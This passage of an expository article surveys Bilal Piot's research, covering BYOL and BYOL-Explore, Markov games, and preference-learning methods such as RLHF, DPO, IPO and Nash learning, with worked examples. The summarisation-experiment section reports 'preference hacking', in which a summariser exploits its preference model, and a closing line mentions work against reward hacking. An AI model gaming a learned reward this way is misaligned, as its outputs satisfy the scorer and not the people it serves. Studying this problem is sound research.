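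The last step follows the rule ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ, where ξ is a target weight, θ is the online weight and τ starts at 0.996. If ξ is 1 and θ is 2, the new target weight is 1.004. Grill and colleagues took the idea of a slowly changing target from deep reinforcement learning, where DQN and its successors use one to stabilise their value estimates.

To test the representation, they froze it and trained a simple linear classifier on it with labels from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. With a common network called ResNet-50, BYOL classified 74.3% of test images correctly. The previous best method without labels had reached 73.0%, and a strong network trained with labels reached 78.9%. A larger version of BYOL reached 79.6%. These were leading results in 2020. BYOL also depended less on the choice of image alterations than the contrastive method SimCLR. With cropping alone, BYOL's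 accuracy fell by 13.1 percentage points, while SimCLR's fell by 27.6.

### Why BYOL does not collapse

If both networks gave the same output for every image, every prediction would be correct and BYOL's loss would be zero, but the representation would contain no information. Contrastive methods prevent this collapse with negative examples, and BYOL's loss has nothing to replace them.

Grill and colleagues found that BYOL depended on both its predictor and its slowly updated target network. In shorter training runs, BYOL scored 72.5%, but only 0.2% without the predictor and 0.3% when the target copied the online network at every step. They suspected that the slow target gave the predictor time to keep up. In support of this, BYOL still reached 66.5% without the slow target when they made the predictor learn faster.

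Piot co-wrote two papers on the question that appeared at the ICML conference in 2023. The first, *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022), analysed a simplified agent that predicts its own representation of the next state. The representation is a matrix Φ with one row for each state and k columns. Tang and colleagues proved that ΦᵀΦ stays constant during training if the steps are tiny, the predictor is always the best linear one for the current Φ, and the update treats the target as fixed.

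This product contains the lengths of the columns and the angles between them. The columns can therefore rotate, but they can't shrink to zero or become identical. This is because the error of the best least-squares linear predictor is uncorrelated with its inputs, so an update based on that error is at right angles to every existing column. In simulations on 100 random Markov decision processes, two columns that started perpendicular stayed nearly perpendicular. They began to align when the team corrupted the predictor or let the update change the target.

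Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee a useful representation. Tang and colleagues also showed that the representation captures more and more of the main patterns in how states follow one another, but their proof assumes symmetric transition probabilities. Many games don't meet this assumption, because moves are often easier to make than to undo.

In *The Edge of Orthogonality*, Richemond, Tam and colleagues (2023) studied BYOL on images, again with a linear predictor. They showed that the best predictor acts approximately as an orthogonal projection, which keeps some directions in the data and discards the rest. On ImageNet, the number of directions it kept grew during training, whereas in a collapse it would shrink. Replacing the trained linear predictor with ones calculated from formulas improved accuracy, which supports their account. However, BYOL's usual predictor is nonlinear, so both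 papers explain a simpler version of the method than the one people used.

### BYOL-Explore

Researchers soon applied the same kind of prediction to games. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) describes an agent that adds this prediction to Rainbow to improve its representation. In *BYOL-Explore* (2022), Guo, Thakoor and colleagues also used the prediction error as an intrinsic reward. Piot is the last of that paper's fourteen authors and one of eight marked as equal contributors.

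In BYOL-Explore, future observations replace the second view of an image. The online network summarises what the agent has seen and done so far. Given the agent's next actions, it predicts the target network's representation of what the agent will see, up to ten steps ahead in the three-dimensional tests. The policy earns a reward for reaching places where these predictions are poor. As training improves the predictions, the reward for those places shrinks and the agent moves on. The method can also subtract the average error and set negative results to zero. With an average of 1.0, an error of 1.4 gives a reward of 0.4 and an error of 0.7 gives none.

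The main test was DM-HARD-8, a set of eight first-person, three-dimensional tasks. In each, the agent must use objects in the right order to reach an apple, which gives the only reward. The shapes, colours and positions of the objects change every time. Earlier agents had made significant progress only with human demonstrations. A single BYOL-Explore agent, trained on all eight tasks together without demonstrations, performed strongly on five and beat the human score on four. Two older curiosity methods received no reward on most of the tasks.

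Predicting a learned representation was essential. With a fixed random target, the agent did well on a task that mainly required moving around but failed on tasks that required handling objects. BYOL-Explore did poorly on two tasks, possibly because they had more varied objects and required the agent to remember earlier clues. On the ten hardest Atari exploration games, the standard version fell just short of the human level overall. A version with one-step predictions and longer training sequences exceeded the human level on all ten.

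Guo and colleagues limited their conclusions to fairly deterministic environments. Prediction error is a risky reward in more random ones, because an agent can't learn to predict pure chance and may keep returning to it. They named NetHack, a highly random game, as a challenge for later work. Piot continued to work on exploration, and ML Anthology lists him as last author of a 2024 paper on long-term novelty.

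Recent work still refers to the older methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length text, teaches Rainbow and what was learned by removing its components. *KEA* (2025), a paper on coordinating exploration strategies, cites Never Give Up and Noisy Networks.

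## Games and human preferences

The agents described so far learned in environments that did not adapt to them. Learning is harder when the opponent is also learning. Piot worked on this problem in Lille with Julien Pérolat, several years before his papers on human preferences.

### Markov games

A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to several players. Each player chooses an action, and the rewards and the next state depend on everyone's choices. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss.

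*Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues, 2015) uses a betting game called Alesia as its example. A token starts in the middle of a row of five squares, and each player has a budget. Both players bet at the same time and lose what they bet, and the higher bidder moves the token one square towards their own side. A player wins by moving the token off the board on their side.

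A predictable player does badly at Alesia. If a player always opens with 3, the opponent can bet 4 and win the square, or bet 1 and save money. Good strategies are therefore partly random, and the goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

The standard algorithms alternate between two steps. The greedy step treats each state as a small one-round game and finds the best random strategy, given the current estimates of what later states are worth. The evaluation step updates those estimates, assuming that the opponent replies as well as possible. In large games both steps are approximate, and their errors accumulate. Perolat and colleagues proved that the final strategy falls short of the best one by at most

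(2γε + ε′) / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest evaluation error and ε′ the largest greedy error. When γ is 0.9, this equals 180ε + 100ε′. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, total values lie between −10 and 10, and an evaluation error of only 0.01 could cost 1.8.

An earlier result covered worst-case errors for one of these algorithms. The new analysis also covered average errors, which the theory of learning from data can usually control. If one player has no influence on the game, the bound matches the known bound for a single agent.

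Pérolat, Piot and colleagues published two more papers in 2016. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Strategies* obtained better bounds for strategies that change over time, again in zero-sum games. *Softened Approximate Policy Iteration for Markov Games* returned to the Bellman residual, which Piot had minimised for single agents in 2014, and showed that leading algorithms for zero-sum games amount to applying Newton's method, a standard optimisation technique, to that residual.

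Pérolat, Strub and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium for General-Sum Markov Games from Batch Data*, dropped the zero-sum condition and allowed more than two players, who might cooperate in some states and compete in others. They also allowed the learner only a fixed set of recordings, as in Piot's thesis. In such games, value estimates alone are not enough to find an equilibrium, so the team trained two networks for each player, one for values and one for the strategy. Training minimised the sum of two residuals:

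- how far the player's values are from satisfying the Bellman equation for a best reply to the other players
- how far the same values are from satisfying the Bellman equation for the strategies currently in use

If both are zero, no player can earn more by switching strategy, so the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The team tested the method on random games with 100 states and up to five players. After training, players could gain no more than 8% on average by switching to a best reply. The conditions were favourable because players took turns, actions had predictable outcomes, and the recordings covered states and actions evenly. Results were less conclusive when the team added randomness to the outcomes of actions.

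Pérolat was later the first author of a 2022 paper in *Science* on DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned to play the board game Stratego. Piot was one of the paper's 34 authors.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Piot's papers on language models start from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training these models on human judgements. Like inverse reinforcement learning, RLHF infers a reward from people's behaviour, but it uses comparisons, in which people choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. These choices are called preference data.

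RLHF first fits a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y). It usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers y to y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Scores of 3 and 1 differ by 2, so judges should choose the first response about 88% of the time. Scores of 103 and 101 lead to the same prediction.

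RLHF then trains the language model's policy π to maximise

average reward − τ × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model before preference training. KL is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y from the trained model π. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they diverge, and τ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, removes the separate reward model. For any reward, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ). The difference in reward between two responses therefore equals τh, where

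h = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′))

The quantity h measures how far training has shifted the odds between two responses. If the reference policy gives them equal probability and the trained policy gives them 73% and 27%, h is about 1. DPO substitutes τh for the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to fit the judges' choices. Its loss for each comparison is −log σ(τh), where y is the response the judge preferred.

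### IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, first released in October 2023, placed both methods in one framework. Their general objective, ΨPO, is to maximise

average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) − τ × KL(π, π_ref)

where y comes from the policy in training, y′ comes from the policy that produced the data, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ(q) is log(q/(1 − q)) and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. If Ψ(q) is simply q, the identity function, the objective becomes identity preference optimisation, or IPO.

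The logarithm puts great weight on near-certain preferences. Raising a response's win rate from 99% to 99.3% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. At 100%, the value is infinite, so no finite penalty can balance it.

Suppose there are only two responses, judges always prefer the first, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. DPO's loss keeps falling as the second response becomes less likely, so training drives its probability to zero, whatever the value of τ. Under IPO, the first response has an average win rate of 0.75 against the data policy, because half its comparisons are against itself and count as ties, and the second has a win rate of 0.25. The best policy gives the first response a probability of σ(0.5/τ), which is about 0.99 when τ is 0.1, 0.73 when τ is 0.5, and 0.52 when τ is 5, so τ still controls how far the model moves from the reference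 policy.

People rarely all prefer the same response, but a small sample of judges may be unanimous. If 80% of people prefer one response, three random judges will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). When they do, DPO treats the preference as certain. Given the true figure of 80%, DPO with τ = 0.5 would give that response a probability of 0.94, and IPO would give it 0.65. IPO therefore favors the preferred response less strongly even when the data are accurate, which a developer may or may not want.

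To train on recorded choices, IPO uses a squared loss:

(h − 1/(2τ))²

Each comparison appears in the data in both orders. One order pulls h towards 1/τ and the other pulls it towards 0, so the target is halfway between them, at 1/(2τ). When τ is 0.5, the target is 1, which matches the 73% and 27% above. Unlike DPO's loss, this loss rises again if h exceeds the target.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggested that RLHF often avoids the problem by accident. Developers regularise the reward model, so its scores stay finite even when all the judges agree. DPO lacks this protection because it has no reward model, though stopping training early can also limit overfitting.

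The experiments used only toy problems with three or four possible responses, no prompts and no language model. In one, three recorded comparisons ranked three responses from best to worst. DPO moved all the probability to the top response for every τ tested, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when τ was large. This confirms the mathematics but provides little evidence about language models, which the researchers left to future work. Their proof that IPO has a unique solution also requires the data to cover every response the reference policy can produce, and language models can produce far more responses than any data set contains. In an example with one response missing from the data, infinitely many policies minimised the loss.

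In March 2026 the website Paper Digest ranked Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' theoretical paper as the most influential from the AISTATS 2024 conference, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites it. Neither the ranking nor the citation measures how often developers choose IPO over DPO.

### Nash learning

IPO removed the need for scores, but it still measures a policy's success against a fixed opponent, the policy that produced the data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) instead measures success against every possible policy. Piot is the last author and one of nine marked as equal contributors. The paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2024.

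Part of their case is that groups of people can have preferences that no set of scores can represent. Suppose three judges rank responses A, B and C as follows:

| Judge | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Each judge is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No set of scores can match these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

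Munos and colleagues instead train a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the chance that a person prefers the first. They then look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In the example, a policy that always answers A loses to one that always answers C. A policy that chooses each response a third of the time wins exactly half of its comparisons against any other policy, so it is the Nash equilibrium.

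They argue that this respects differences between people better than a single score. In another of their examples, three groups each have one strong preference, and these preferences form a circle. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, RLHF without a drift penalty always gives the same response, and a small change in the groups' sizes can make it switch entirely to another. The equilibrium gives the three responses with probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32%, which change only gradually. Whether a near-random choice serves people better is a value judgement, since each person still gets just one response.

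The two goals can differ even when scores fit the preferences perfectly. Munos and colleagues constructed a case in which restricting the choice of policies makes the one with the highest average score lose to another, which wins 50.5% of comparisons.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy: m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ητ) × π_ref(y)^(ητ)
2. Raise the probability of responses that tend to beat the mixture: new π(y) ∝ m(y) × exp(η × P(y beats m))

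The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and η is the step size. Suppose the current policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, the reference policy gives each a third, η is 1 and τ is 0.1. The mixture is then about 57% A, 21% B and 21% C. Against responses drawn from this mixture, A wins 50% of comparisons, B wins 44% and C wins 56%. C wins most often because it beats A, the most common response. The new policy is about 57% A, 20% B and 23% C.

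Munos and colleagues proved that these steps converge on the equilibrium of a game in which the drift penalty also applies to both players. The distance to the equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of steps. In many older methods, only the average of all past policies converges, which would mean storing many copies of a language model. Nash-MD needs just the current and reference policies. The proof covers only policies stored as a table with one probability per response. The version for neural networks takes a single approximate step at a time and mixes the policies one word fragment at a time, which produces a slightly different mixture from the one in the proof.

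### The summarisation experiment

The team tested this version on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model on 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model agreed with people on about 78% of test cases and the reward model on about 76%. They then trained summarisers for 10,000 steps, varying β, the weight of the initial model in the opponent's mixture. At β = 0 the summariser plays against itself, and at β = 1 it plays only against the initial model. A much larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the results in place of people:

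| β | Wins against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 | 14.8% |

The margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points, so only two of the settings clearly beat RLHF. The uneven results between 0.125 and 0.5 suggest that chance differences between training runs may also matter. The two methods relied on different learned models. Munos and colleagues presented the experiment as an illustration that Nash-MD can work with language models, and did not claim to have shown that Nash learning is better.

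The result for β = 1 is also indirect evidence about IPO, whose objective has the same form when the initial model produced the data. The summariser trained with β = 1 beat the initial model 94% of the time but lost badly to almost every other model. Munos and colleagues suspected "preference hacking", in which a model exploits the preference model by adapting too closely to one opponent. They had hoped that optimising preferences directly could avoid reward hacking, but this result suggests that a similar problem can still occur. However, the experiment did not test IPO's squared loss, and the team used the same weak drift penalty for every value of β.

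Munos and colleagues cited the DeepNash paper, along with papers on other methods whose latest policy converges. They did not cite the Lille papers on Markov games, although the Lille work also looked for equilibria.

### Online and multi-turn feedback

IPO and Nash learning are closely related. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), again with Piot as last author, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues introduced an online version of IPO, in which the current model generates both responses and a preference model chooses between them. They proved that the policy minimising the online IPO loss is the Nash equilibrium of the game with drift penalties, and that the average update is the same as in self-play.

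This matters in practice because recorded data contain little information about responses the model has only recently started producing. Online IPO also learns from both responses in a pair, while Nash-MD updates the probability of only one, so online IPO may make better use of each comparison. Another variant, IPO-MD, generates responses from a mixture of the current and reference policies, as Nash-MD does for its opponent.

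The equivalence does not extend to DPO in general. With two responses, online DPO and online IPO have different objectives unless judges are evenly split. Calandriello and colleagues compared online versions of these methods on summarisation, tuning the settings separately for each. Munos and colleagues used one set of settings for all their Nash methods, and thought this contrast in tuning might explain some of the differences between the two papers' results.

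Piot is also the last author of two related papers from 2024. *Generalized Preference Optimization*, with Yunhao Tang as first author, trains on recorded preferences against a fixed opponent, as IPO does. DBLP lists eighteen authors for *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, including Rafailov, the first author of DPO. It also lists Piot as one of many authors on the report for Gemma 2, Google's family of open language models.

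All these methods rely on judgments of single responses. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argued in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* that this is too limited for tasks that need planning. In the earlier ticket example, a judge comparing single turns might prefer an immediate booking to a question, even though asking makes the right booking more likely. Shani and colleagues extended the Nash approach to whole conversations and proved that their algorithm converges to an equilibrium when the transitions and preferences are known. According to Google's abstract of the paper, the algorithm matched ordinary reinforcement learning in a test environment with an explicit reward. Munos and colleagues noted as a weakness that the guaranteed speed of convergence depends on the smallest non-zero probability in the reference policy, which can be tiny for a language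 model.

Piot had three papers at ICLR 2025, according to ML Anthology. He is ninth of thirteen authors on *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, which applies multi-turn preferences to mathematics. He is second of twelve on *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, which is about learning from feedback that may not come in pairs. The third, *RRM*, is about making reward models more robust against reward hacking, so his work on preferences still included reward models.
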